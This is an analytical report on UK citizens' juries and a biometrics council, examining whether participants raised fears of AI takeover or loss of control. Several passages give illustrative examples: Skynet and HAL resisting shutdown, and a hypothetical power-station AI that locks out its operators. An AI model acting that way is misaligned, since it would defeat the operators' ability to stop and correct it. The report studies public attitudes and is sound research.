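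The main criminal justice case was Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, presented it with Marion Oswald, an academic who had helped develop a framework for using such tools. HART estimated a person's risk of reoffending from 34 variables, mostly about previous offences but also including gender and postcode. Custody officers used the result to help select people for a four-month programme that let participants avoid a criminal conviction.

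Jurors feared that postcodes would introduce bias, and some thought HART's accuracy of 62% was too low. They asked whether officers could overrule the tool and whether officers would lose their jobs to it. The experts repeatedly assured them that an officer would consider HART's result alongside other information. In later sessions on facial recognition, jurors' main concern was that the police were institutionally racist and would use the technology in a racist way.

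In its final conditions, the jury asked for unbiased training data, limits on data collection, independent audits, a back-up in case of malfunction, and legal rights to an explanation and an appeal. Jurors also wanted automated systems only to make predictions, with a trained professional making the decision. All these conditions are ways of overseeing a single system. Like the people who asked the Royal Society for an override, the jurors assumed that the professional could reject the computer's recommendation.

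### The "Terminator-style" question

The jury began by discussing how people make decisions, such as whether an elderly parent should go into residential care. Jess Montgomery, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, then explained algorithms and machine learning. Montgomery described machine learning as "narrow AI", which can do one task intelligently, and said experts thought systems with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away and might never be possible.

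Jurors then put technical questions to the experts. One asked how far "they" were going to take machine learning and how far it could go, and added, "Is it going to be Terminator-style?" The RSA doesn't date the question but describes it after the explanation of key terms, so the juror probably asked it during the first weekend in May.

The juror seems to have brought up the *Terminator* films unprompted, as they don't appear in the set question, the three cases or the RSA's summary of Montgomery's talk. But Montgomery had just raised the subject of human-level AI, if only to explain that machine learning was something else. Another juror referred to Montgomery by name when asking whether AI's narrow intelligence would become general. The RSA lists the questions without the surrounding conversation, so it is impossible to be certain what prompted the reference to the films.

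By itself, the juror's question expresses a general worry about takeover. The juror didn't describe what might happen, and people also use "Terminator" to mean any frightening robot. In the films, a military computer network called Skynet turns against people, resists being shut down and starts a nuclear war that kills most of them. A juror with that plot in mind would have been asking about both loss of control and extinction.

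Other questions that the RSA collected from jurors, without any film reference, came closer to loss of control.

| What jurors asked | Kind of statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How far machine learning would go, and whether it would be "Terminator-style" | General takeover worry | No account of what would happen |
| Whether narrow AI would become general | None of the four | It concerns ability and doesn't mention control |
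| What would happen if a system learned in an unintended way | Just short of loss of control | Nothing suggests that people couldn't correct it |
| How to stop AI becoming malicious, or people using it maliciously | Just short of loss of control | It assumes that prevention may be possible, and half of it concerns misuse |
| Whether people could stop AI learning at some point, to keep control of it | Loss of control, as a borderline case | It raises the possibility that people couldn't stop the system |
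| What to do if a system produced morally unacceptable results | Oversight of one system | The example was left-handed people defaulting on loans more often |

The question about stopping AI from learning is the clearest example of loss of control in the project, though the juror didn't mention the AI doing anything harmful. The RSA also reports that some jurors, particularly older ones, struggled with the idea that machines no longer needed programming, because they found it hard to imagine how people could control machines that taught themselves. This is better evidence of concern about control than the *Terminator* question, which is a single quotation, because it is the organisers' finding about several people.

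#### What happened to these questions

The RSA records no answer to the *Terminator* question, but it gives what amounts to an answer about stopping AI from learning. It says organisations should make clear to the public, among other things, that a system is tested thoroughly before use and stops training on new data at that point. Ending the training would prevent the system from changing after its release. It wouldn't fully answer the juror who asked about unintended learning, because a system could learn something unwanted before release and the tests might miss it.

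The rest of that list covers people's control over the data used for training, organisations' accountability, and protection against hackers. Jurors had asked whether people could control a machine that taught itself. The RSA's response mostly covered what an organisation should tell its users and how it should protect them.

The *Terminator* question appears twice in the final report, including in the executive summary, but it had no effect on the conditions that jurors set. Jurors came closest to it in a list of questions they recommended to other citizens, which includes "Will expertise of AI become more varied in the future?" That question seems to come from the discussion of narrow and general AI, and the RSA left it out of the shorter list in the executive summary.

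In the RSA's press release, its director of economics, Asheem Singh, warned of a future in which "regulators lose control of these systems" without public consent. No juror used the phrase "lose control". Singh was worried about institutions falling behind technology and didn't describe machines acting against people's wishes.

### The "alarmist concerns"

The RSA writes in the executive summary that the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns" about automated decision systems, and that more nuanced concerns about transparency and explanation emerged. It doesn't identify the alarmist concerns.

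To demonstrate uses of AI, the organisers gave jurors several examples to try, including the voice assistant Siri, a drawing program that guessed what they were drawing, and a chapter of Harry Potter written with a predictive-text keyboard. The organisers noticed that the exercise also helped to "assuage some citizens' fear of general AI", as jurors saw how difficult it was to perfect a single narrow application. The RSA used the same verb, "assuage", earlier when discussing alarmist concerns, which suggests that fear of general AI was at least one of them. The RSA doesn't explain what these jurors thought general AI would do.

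Fear of losing jobs is a less likely candidate, because the RSA says it was "pervasive throughout". Another possibility is the worry that a computer would judge people and nobody could reason with it. The experts addressed this worry about HART by explaining that a custody officer would make the final decision.

The only evidence that the process reduced anyone's fears is the organisers' impressions. The RSA quotes no juror who had stopped worrying, and one juror said that learning more had left them with "more questions and uncertainty". Balaram and colleagues had promised to survey the jurors to find out what difference an informed discussion made, but the final report contains no results from such a survey.

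If the organisers' impression was right, the simplest explanation is that better information corrected a misunderstanding, and the RSA's account of the exercise directly supports this. A person who imagines recruitment software as an early version of Skynet is mistaken, and trying some clumsy AI programs is a sensible way to find that out.

However, the exercise could only show what AI was like in 2018. The juror who mentioned *Terminator* had asked how far the technology could go, and jurors could learn little about that from the quality of a Harry Potter chapter. ChatGPT, released four and a half years later, could write a much better one in seconds. Montgomery reported that experts expected human-level AI to take decades, if it came at all. None of the other speakers whose talks the RSA describes offered a different forecast or discussed what might happen if such systems arrived.

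The other explanation is that jurors stopped expressing the fear because the format gave them no opportunity to discuss it. The set question hung on the wall at every session, and when jurors kept returning to jobs, facilitators reminded them of their responsibility to answer it. The RSA recommends that future organisers try to "contain discussion" of such concerns, perhaps by holding an early session about them. Jurors who still feared general AI would have had good reason to think they shouldn't raise it, and the organisers could have wrongly taken their silence to mean they had been reassured.

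The jurors' concern about jobs complicates this explanation. Facilitators treated it as a distraction, yet the jury's conditions include policies to protect people against unemployment caused by automated decision systems. A strong enough worry could therefore reach the recommendations despite the facilitators' reminders. But the employment lawyer had also raised the subject, asking jurors what limits society might want when machines took over people's tasks. The RSA doesn't record any speaker asking a similar question about general AI.

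Both explanations are probably partly true. The demonstrations seem to have reassured some jurors about the technology they were shown. The set question better explains why the conditions contain nothing about machines that people can't control. The RSA's use of "alarmist" also suggests that its staff saw the fear as something to calm rather than examine.

### DeepMind's role

DeepMind funded the jury through its Ethics & Society unit. In an annex to the final report, the RSA calls the company the jury's commissioner but says it "played no role in the process of devising or delivering the jury". The RSA also says that a commissioning body normally helps to set the question, but that the RSA's own research team posed this one.

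Other descriptions suggest closer cooperation. In its first announcement, the RSA said that it and DeepMind would "co-produce a series of events". In a blog post for the launch of the final report, Singh wrote that the jury was "created in partnership" with the company. When a reader of the first announcement asked about commercial influence, the RSA replied that its own team was running the project independently and that the advisory board would be independent of DeepMind and its owners. These statements leave some doubt about how much DeepMind contributed to the early plans, but none of them shows that the company chose the set question or removed a topic.

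After the announcement, the RSA dropped democratic debate as a subject, which it had illustrated with Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to target voters, and added recruitment and healthcare. It doesn't explain the change. DeepMind had a reason to care what people thought about AI in the NHS, because the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, cited problems with the company's Royal Free hospital collaboration as a warning about ignoring the public's values. But this isn't evidence that DeepMind chose healthcare as a subject.

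DeepMind was also willing to discuss human control in public. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the company started from the premise that all AI applications should "remain under meaningful human control". But DeepMind assigned the safety of future systems to its technical safety teams, while Ethics & Society handled the public discussions. That division may have made a jury funded by Ethics & Society less likely to spend time on systems that didn't yet exist.

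Three of the people involved, Beddoes, Montgomery and Singler, also contributed to Involve's roundtables, which DeepMind supported. Participants in the roundtables favoured discussing specific uses of AI. A shared belief that this was good practice could explain the jury's narrow agenda, even if DeepMind gave no instructions.

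## The ICO juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019

The RSA's jurors wanted people to have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2019, four months after the RSA's jurors last met, two new juries began to consider for the ICO whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. Most of the 36 jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. They talked about wrong diagnoses, biased data and who would answer for mistakes. One summary of the project mentions an early fear that robots might take over. Neither the researchers' paper nor the ICO's report mentions human extinction or AI that people can't stop.

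### Why the regulator wanted an answer

In October 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who had reviewed how to expand the UK's AI industry, recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. The Institute is the UK's national body for data science and AI. In April 2018 the government asked the two organisations to develop it, and they called the work Project ExplAIn. They published the juries' results in June 2019 in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* and used them to prepare guidance for organisations.

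The law didn't settle how much organisations had to explain. The General Data Protection Regulation required them to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects. Recital 71 of the regulation said people should also be able to get an explanation after such a decision. But recitals guide how the regulation is interpreted and aren't binding, and legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles, as van der Veer and colleagues point out. The ICO also wanted its guidance to help organisations go beyond the law and meet people's expectations, so it had to find out what those were.

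The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester. The centre was studying public attitudes to AI in healthcare, which probably explains why half the scenarios were medical. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, managed the project and designed the juries with the Jefferson Center, which invented the format. Two of the Center's staff led both juries. According to the Jefferson Center, the Coventry jury met from 18 to 22 February and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.

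Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate and consistent.

### Three imaginary systems

On the first two days, jurors heard from four experts. Sofia Olhede, a statistician, introduced the tension between accuracy and explanations, and Rhiannon Webster, a lawyer, covered data protection. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist, argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, argued for explanations.

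On the next two days, the jurors worked through the scenarios. For each one, they read a description and watched an interview with someone who knew the field. Allan Tucker, another computer scientist, explained how AI would work in that setting and took questions. Small groups listed the advantages and disadvantages of the same three systems in every scenario before each juror voted for one.

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation |
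|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows "if–then" rules that human experts have written | 75%, below a human expert | Full: people can trace its reasoning from start to end |
| B | Uses a random forest, an older kind of machine learning | 85%, similar to a human expert | Partial: people can find out which factors matter, but not how |
| C | Uses a deep neural network, a highly complex model that learns from a large amount of data | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

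So a full explanation meant accepting many more mistakes. In every 100 decisions, system A would make 25 mistakes and system C only five. The organisers chose these figures to give jurors a clear and consistent choice, and didn't intend them to match the performance of real systems.

The stroke scenario involved a system that used symptoms, medical history and brain scans to identify a stroke and judge its severity. Hospitals don't always have a specialist available, so emergency doctors often make this diagnosis, less accurately than a specialist would. In the kidney scenario, the system estimated how likely each patient was to reject a transplant, and only low-risk patients received priority. In the recruitment scenario, the system used a company's existing data to predict which applicants would perform well, and offered them interviews. In the last scenario, the system selected people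 accused of minor offences for a rehabilitation programme instead of court, much as Durham Constabulary's HART did.

### How the jurors voted

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Thought an explanation was very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

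In the stroke scenario, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and reaching a diagnosis quickly. They also pointed out that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. In the kidney transplant scenario, jurors thought patients mostly needed to know that the hospital had found a match. One group in Coventry said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors also wanted to avoid wasting organs that another patient could have used.

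Accuracy mattered less to jurors in recruitment because they doubted that any vacancy had one best candidate. They preferred a system that could help rejected applicants do better next time. The two juries differed most on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B.

Jurors debated criminal justice more passionately than anything else. Many wanted the system to show offenders what they needed to change, and to show everyone that it had treated people fairly. One Manchester juror doubted that AI could judge something "as abstract as potential to reoffend". Eight people still chose system C. Jurors who saw advantages in it said it would lower the risk to the public and remove individual officers' biases.

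On the final day, no juror thought that AI systems should explain their decisions in every context, and only one thought they should do so where a human decision-maker normally wouldn't. Where people would usually give reasons, most jurors wanted AI explanations to resemble human ones. *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (Hubbard, 2019) reports that some specialists at the ICO's industry roundtables questioned this standard, arguing that people sometimes give misleading reasons to benefit themselves or placate somebody.

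Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that entitling people to an explanation in all circumstances might go against their wishes and interests. In their guidance, the ICO and the Turing Institute instead advised organisations to consider the setting and effects of each system, and to be transparent and accountable.

### The risks jurors raised

In the medical scenarios, jurors mainly discussed the risk of error, which led them to ask about responsibility. A group in Coventry asked who would be responsible if system C made a wrong diagnosis "with fatal consequences". Another Coventry juror objected that a kidney patient would have "no recourse when something goes wrong".

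Jurors discussed bias in every scenario except stroke. They noticed that hospitals would have little data on how transplants worked in sicker patients, because those patients seldom received them. A system could therefore favour healthier people. In recruitment, one juror feared that data about past high performers would reflect old prejudices and miss qualities such as honesty. Most jurors who discussed bias thought explanations would help people find and challenge it. Some instead hoped AI would correct the prejudices of human decision-makers.

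Jurors also worried about losing human contact. In the criminal justice scenario, some preferred system A because it involved more conversation with police officers, who could take a person's remorse into account. In the kidney scenario, jurors were content for a computer to make the match but expected a doctor to tell the patient and answer questions.

One Coventry juror questioned whether human oversight would work. The juror wrote that doctors "wouldn't trust themselves" against a machine that was almost always right, and would sometimes follow its advice when it was wrong. Others feared that doctors would rely too heavily on the technology and lose their skills. Participants who asked the Royal Society for an override, and RSA jurors who wanted a professional to make the final decision, had assumed that people would use those powers.

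The juror's remark describes a small-scale version of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. It counts as a concern about oversight of one system, because the machine doesn't resist anybody and the hospital could retrain its doctors or withdraw the system. The scenario had prompted the juror to think about doctors and diagnostic software, but the juror went beyond a general complaint about dependence on machines and explained more precisely how the safeguard could fail.

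### "The robots might take over"

The only remark about AI taking over appears in *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a web page from HeRC, a health data research centre in Manchester. The page lists jurors' initial worries that AI was putting people out of work, that hackers could attack it because it relied on data, and that "the robots might take over". HeRC doesn't attribute the words to a particular juror or describe what the robots might do. The remark expresses a general worry about takeover, without enough detail to count as loss of control.

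The jurors themselves probably raised the idea of machines taking over, since none of the listed talks was about it. The first afternoon began with a session on "current perceptions of AI", in which they could bring up anything they already associated with AI. But HeRC doesn't say when the remark came up, and the next item that afternoon might also have prompted it.

The film was *The Joy of AI*, a BBC documentary presented by the physicist Jim Al-Khalili. Its producer, Wingspan Productions, describes it as "refreshingly optimistic" and promises an explanation of why machines that outperform the human mind shouldn't "spook us". The producer's description also quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. BBC Select's summary, *Artificial Intelligence has moved from sci-fi to hard reality*, says Al-Khalili argues that AI will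 improve our lives and "(hopefully) not destroy us". Both descriptions are publicity, and it is unclear whether the jurors watched the whole film. If they did, they probably heard at least a passing reference to the fear that AI could destroy us, along with reasons not to share it.

After listing the early worries, HeRC asks what will happen if AI that nobody can explain starts going wrong, and adds, "And would we even know?" These questions may paraphrase the jurors or be the page writer's own. They concern oversight, specifically whether people could notice a fault.

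HeRC then says that the jurors soon realised AI was already in use, for example in lending and dating apps, and came to recognise its benefits. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that they had thought of AI as "something in films", and not the sort they would watch. Learning about dating apps would correct the idea that AI existed only in films, but it would do less to answer a question about what much more capable machines might do. HeRC reports no discussion of that question.

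When the Jefferson Center wrote about the project afterwards, it also referred to such films, contrasting "rogue cyborgs and evil computers", such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with everyday AI that filters emails and recommends music. HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew when they plan to disconnect it, so the film is a story about loss of control. The Center mentioned HAL as an example of how popular culture portrays AI, and didn't say that any juror had brought it up.

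The peer-reviewed paper doesn't include the remark about robots, though all four researchers named on HeRC's page co-wrote the paper. They and their colleagues were analysing why jurors preferred one system to another, and a fear of robots taking over had little to do with that.

Each jury also wrote a report in its own words. Van der Veer and colleagues say the themes in these reports strongly matched their own findings. Loss of control is therefore unlikely to have been a major theme, though it could still have come up in a single comment.

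### Opaque systems and uncontrolled ones

It's easy to confuse an AI system that people can't understand with one they can't control. System C was the first kind, which specialists call a "black box". People could see what went in and what came out, but couldn't follow how the system got from one to the other. A doctor wouldn't be able to find out why it had diagnosed a stroke, but could order another scan or ignore the result, and the hospital could stop using the system.

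Loss of control could also occur without this kind of opacity. Suppose an AI system running a power station recorded an accurate reason for everything it did, but locked its operators out and kept running against their orders. The operators would be unable to stop it even though they understood why it acted as it did.

The two problems are connected because explanations can help people notice that a system is doing something they didn't intend. Without explanations, they may find out later, perhaps after serious damage. But the jurors were considering only what an individual patient, job applicant or suspect should learn about a decision. Those who voted for system C were accepting a diagnosis without reasons, but they weren't agreeing to let a machine operate beyond human control.

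### Did the briefing material sway the votes?

The ICO acknowledged that its juries might have trusted the accurate systems too much. It wrote that the organisers had arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about robustness (how reliably a system works when conditions change or its data is unusual). This may have led jurors to consider explanations less. The organisers had accepted this compromise to keep the task simple, make the three systems clearly different, and find out what people thought of highly accurate but opaque AI, which they expected to become more common.

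The ICO identified two other weaknesses. Some experts argue that organisations can explain even very accurate systems, although it is harder, so they may not have to choose between accuracy and explanations. The questions may also have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the 95% who received a correct decision from system C. After seeing the results, some participants in the industry roundtables wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

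The witnesses differed between scenarios too. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a Stroke Association support worker. In the others, they heard from people who might use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or anyone the police had wrongly assessed. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the comparison between healthcare and the other areas.

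At least one juror gave a witness's information as a reason for a vote in the stroke scenario. The juror wrote that, according to what the jury had heard, "most stroke victims don't usually ask how the stroke was diagnosed". This doesn't show that the information was misleading, or that the juror would have voted differently without it.

Some evidence also points against a strong effect. System C had the same 95% accuracy in all four scenarios, but its support ranged from 33 votes for kidney transplants to eight in criminal justice. An emphasis on accuracy can't explain that difference by itself, though the choice of witnesses might have contributed. The two juries also voted differently on recruitment despite receiving identical materials. The documentary may have supplied some of the missing information about robustness, since Wingspan Productions describes a scene in which changing a few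 pixels makes a computer mistake a dog for a trombone.

Nobody can measure the effect of the briefing from these two juries, because the organisers gave both the same materials. This let the researchers check whether a second group would reach similar results, but it left them without a comparison group. To test the ICO's suspicion, they would have needed to assign people at random to juries with different briefings, for example by telling only half the juries how system C might fail. With 18 people in each jury, they would also have needed several juries of each kind to distinguish the briefing's effect from chance. The ICO's caveat is plausible and comes from people who knew the materials well, but the juries didn't test it.

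The ballot limited the jurors more obviously. In the published results, every vote in every scenario is for system A, B or C, with no option recorded for rejecting all three. The Manchester juror who doubted that AI could predict reoffending made that comment while voting for one of the systems. This format can show how people rank the three systems but not how many would have preferred none of them.

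In 2019, the ICO asked jurors to choose between two concerns, accuracy and explanations. In 2026, it asked a jury of 20 people a more open question. According to *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026), an article from the law firm Lewis Silkin, the jury had to consider how people could gain as much as possible from neurotechnology, such as devices that record brain activity, while keeping its risks under control. That question let jurors decide for themselves which risks mattered.

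## The Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, a year after the ICO's jurors compared imaginary systems, the Citizens' Biometrics Council examined technologies that banks, schools, shops and police forces were already using to recognise people by their bodies. Its 50 members talked mainly about surveillance, discrimination, consent and weak regulation. Some feared being controlled by the people and organisations that owned the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 and 2023 reports on the council's views include no findings about human extinction or machines that people can't stop.

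### What biometric technologies do

UK data protection law defines biometric data as data about a person's body or behaviour that can confirm who they are. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), a policy report that drew on the council's work, uses a wider definition, because companies had also begun using faces and voices to guess people's moods and characters. It divides the technologies by purpose:

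- *detection* finds out whether anybody is there, as when a camera looks for a face to focus on;
- *verification* checks that people are who they claim to be, as at an airport passport gate;
- *identification* works out who a stranger is by searching a database, such as a police list of suspects;
- *categorisation* guesses something about a person, such as age, gender or mood.

Most of these technologies now rely on AI, but some can work without it. Police compared fingerprints long before they had computers, and border officials have found people hiding in vehicles by measuring carbon dioxide. Facial recognition depends on AI. A computer trained to detect faces turns each new face into a set of measurements and looks for a match. Emotion recognition also uses AI, but a large review of psychological research found no standard link between people's expressions and their feelings.

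### Fifty members and a question they rewrote

A market research agency recruited the council, aiming for a mix of ages, ethnicities, incomes, political preferences and attitudes to data. The Institute over-represented people from minority ethnic groups, disabled people and LGBTQ+ people because earlier research suggested that biometric technologies put them at greater risk. It also held a separate workshop for each of these groups before the council began, to help design the project. The groups met again afterwards to review the findings, and some of their members sat on the council.

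The council first met in February 2020, over one weekend in Bristol and another in Manchester. Most members had thought about biometric technologies only occasionally, according to *What is or isn't OK when it comes to biometrics?* (Peppin, 2020). Members objected that the question the Institute had written was too complicated and was really at least two questions, and one of them suggested the simpler wording that the council then used. Members therefore had more influence over their question than the RSA's or the ICO's jurors had over theirs, though the Institute had already chosen the subject.

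At the first workshops, members heard from the Institute, the ICO and two companies that develop biometric technology, Yoti and Digital Barriers. The Bristol group also heard from people in law enforcement who were exploring voice and facial recognition. Members discussed real examples, including online fraud detection, police facial recognition and supermarkets estimating customers' ages. They then considered fictional scenarios in which a gym used people's faces to let them in, a bank used fingerprints to give customers access to their accounts, and an airport analysed how passengers walked. Later speakers included academics and campaigners.

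An oversight group helped the Ada Lovelace Institute choose speakers and materials that covered a broad range of views. The group's members, listed on the Institute's web page about the council, included the Metropolitan Police's head of intelligence and covert policing, a Yoti director, an ICO official and two academics. The Institute itself had called for a moratorium on biometrics in 2019, as the trade news site Biometric Update noted in *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance*. If the Institute's views influenced the council's members, they did not lead them to call for sweeping bans.

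The first national COVID-19 lockdown began about halfway through the council's work. The council resumed in September with online workshops of one to two hours and finished in October. Some members dropped out, and the organisers recruited a few replacements. Hopkins Van Mil, a public engagement company that later worked on the People's Panel, facilitated the discussions. The pandemic also gave members new uses of biometrics to consider, which the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed.

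### The risks members discussed

**Surveillance.** Members referred to "Big Brother" and "police states", and talked about countries that had used surveillance to oppress people. More than once, someone asked "who watches the watchers". At the Brighton workshop for one of the extra groups, a participant thought cameras made people more cautious, so that "you stop being as wild, or as wonderful". But many members accepted some loss of privacy in return for safety. "If it's for national security reasons, and now COVID, then I'm not too bothered," one said.

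**Bias and discrimination.** Members learned that some systems were less accurate for people with darker skin. In 2019, a US government laboratory found that commercial facial recognition was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian people than white people. Many members described times when a technical error had harmed them or somebody they knew. A young Black man feared that the technology would repeat the prejudice he already faced, "reinforcing the fact that people like me get stopped for no reason". More accurate software wouldn't remove this worry, because the police would still decide where to use it and whom to look for.

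Some participants objected to having a machine classify them at all. In Brighton, one person said of airport scanners, "My body will tell you I'm trans whether I want to or not." In Manchester, another pointed out that voice assistants don't always understand people with speech impairments, who might lose access to services that rely on this technology.

**Mistrust of police and companies.** The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) reports that participants' past treatment by the police and other institutions strongly affected their views of new technology. "For me the terror comes from the police," said one person in Bristol. Members were also unsure who would hold technology companies to account if they broke their promises. According to Biometric Update, the council concluded that neither government nor industry had shown that the public could trust them with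 these tools.

**Consent.** The council thought people should be able to refuse biometric checks in everyday settings, such as age checks in a shop. Members accepted that this might not be possible during a health emergency or a serious threat to public safety.

Members worried about who would hold their data and for how long. In February, some described banks introducing voice recognition and asked what the banks did with the recordings. A leak of biometric data is more serious than a leaked password, because people can't easily change their faces or fingerprints. But members also saw better security as one of the main benefits of biometrics, which could protect their accounts from fraud.

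**Weak regulation.** Members thought the law was falling behind the technology and that too few organisations were transparent about what they did. An independent legal review, which the Institute commissioned from the barrister Matthew Ryder, later supported their view, finding that the law in England and Wales was fragmented and unclear and that the official who oversaw police use of biometrics had too little power.

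### What the council recommended

The council made 30 recommendations, which the Institute grouped under three headings. Members wanted a more comprehensive law on biometric technologies, an independent body to oversee them, and minimum standards for designing and using them.

The Council's members expected the law to cover businesses as well as the police, and to make organisations destroy biometric data after a reasonable time. They expected an oversight body to investigate complaints and have the power to punish misuse. Developers would have to remove as much bias and error as possible before releasing a product.

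These recommendations extend oversight from one system to a whole class of tools. Like the RSA jury's conditions, they depend on people still being able to overrule or withdraw a faulty product.

### The council meets again, 2022

In January 2022 the Institute invited some of the members to an online workshop to comment on the policy proposals it was drafting for *Countermeasures*. A larger group returned in November to give the ICO their opinion of its plans for regulating biometrics, including new guidance for organisations. Within 48 hours of the invitation, 32 of the original members had agreed to take part. The organisers chose 30 of them for three evening workshops, which included just over five hours of discussion, and paid each person £130.

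Members were pleased that the ICO had considered their recommendations, and many found its plans on fairness and transparency reassuring. They were less confident about enforcement. One imagined the ICO threatening companies with "a jolly good telling off". Others thought a fine of several million pounds would mean little to a company worth billions, and wondered whether executives should face prison. When the organisers asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose rules.

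Council members' main concerns had changed little since 2020, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). Many still wanted new legislation, and members had become even more worried about consent as biometrics spread. One member described a cruise that offered passengers no alternative to facial recognition. Another said, "If everyone is forced to give consent, it's not consent." Members also discussed children at some length after seeing a video about software that checked whether pupils were paying attention.

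Members felt that the technology had advanced quickly since 2020. When the organisers asked whether current or future problems were more important, members leaned slightly towards future ones, perhaps partly because ICO staff had just described how they tried to anticipate new technologies. The Institute published no matching survey from 2020, so readers can't measure how far opinions had moved. The 20 members who didn't return might also have been less worried, or less interested, than those who did.

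### Regulation since the council

The ICO published its draft guidance in August 2023 and later finalised it, but the comprehensive law that members wanted took longer. In 2025 the Institute was still calling for a new regulator. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the Institute's legal analysis found that police guidance on live facial recognition, which scans crowds as they pass, didn't fully cover what the courts required.

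The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still pressing the government in 2026, and sent the Home Secretary the letter *Facial Recognition Technology* on 19 March. The chair had raised concerns the previous December about racial and gender bias and the technology's use on children. The letter mentions a meeting with the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the government had proposed to abolish in 2022.

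Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition had grown. By early 2025 every UK force could search for faces in recorded images through a national database, and a few used live facial recognition. Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, based on a survey of 3,216 people that February, found that 63% were comfortable with police using facial recognition and that 81% wanted officers to check the matches. People were least comfortable with officers identifying someone on the spot with a mobile device. In focus groups, some participants said they were worried about "bad apples" in the police rather than the device.

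### Who controls whom

The council's members had expressed the same kind of mistrust. Several of their remarks mention control or robots, but most of these are not about AI taking over.

| Remark | When | Kind of statement | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take your picture and there's "really nothing you can do about it" | 2020 | None of the four | Unclear |
| Why does anyone need to control people? "It's all about control" | January 2022 | None of the four | Unclear |
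| "We don't want to turn out to be like robots, and rely on biometrics" | January 2022 | General takeover worry, about dependence | Unclear |
| People may become "like robots" because they fear a penalty for the wrong facial expression | January 2022 | None of the four | Unclear |
| Biometrics may go so far that "we're going to have robots instead of children" | November 2022 | General takeover worry at most | The member, after the video about schools |
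| It's "a hell of a task to try and control this" | November 2022 | None of the four | The member, in response to the ICO's plans |

In these remarks, "robots" mostly means people who behave mechanically. Members imagined adults hiding their feelings from a camera and children being constantly monitored, until everyone behaved this way. The remark about children could also mean that machines would replace them, but another member had said of the school video, "I think that's just control." The remarks express a fear of a conformist society in which the technology works exactly as its owners want.

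Control by the owners of AI is different from loss of control over AI. Suppose a city's police use a network of cameras to follow everyone who attends a protest. The police can turn the system off whenever they like, though the protesters can't and may well feel that it is out of control. It would be loss of control only if the network kept tracking people after the police, the city and the manufacturer had all tried to shut it down. The Royal Society's participant who feared "an obedient robot" was also describing control by the owners.

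The two dangers need different remedies. Members proposed fines, public registers and prison sentences, which could deter a police force or a company from misusing its cameras. A fine wouldn't affect a system that its owner could no longer control, although it might make companies more careful before releasing one. Even the member who called control "a hell of a task" was doubting whether the ICO could supervise so many companies, and didn't suggest that the companies couldn't control their own products.

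None of the members quoted in the two reports described a machine taking major decisions by itself. The closest example came from a man who said that strangers often guessed his sexuality from the way he spoke, and that he didn't want technology to do the same. He feared a wrong or intrusive judgement, but not that the machine would act on it against its owner's wishes. No quoted member described a point of no return for society, but members did worry that the ICO would act only after companies had broken the law, when the harm to people might be difficult to undo.

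### Why silence about extinction means little here

The council's focus on biometrics made human extinction an unlikely topic. The systems that members studied recognise or sort people, and have no plans of their own to pursue against anyone's wishes. A person who asks how a gym's face scanner could go wrong will think of a stolen database or a locked door well before extinction. Members also had many questions to settle about the scanners, and the facilitators' job included keeping the discussion on topic.

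Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) found in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* that projects with a narrow policy focus often had the most direct impact, but that this focus also gave organisers considerable freedom to set the agenda and limit what people discussed. The council benefited from its narrow focus because the ICO could compare its draft guidance with the 30 recommendations.

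The last workshop took place on 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the most prominent warnings about extinction came the following spring. If the members had met a year later, they might have had more reason to mention extinction.

However, the members did stray from biometrics. At the first workshops they talked about the future of society and the environment, and a juror in the RSA's project on automated decisions had mentioned *Terminator*. If most of the council had arrived with a strong fear of uncontrollable machines, some trace of it would probably have appeared in the findings. The lack of any such comment is therefore slight evidence that biometrics didn't bring that fear to mind, and much weaker evidence about what the members would have said if asked about AI in general.

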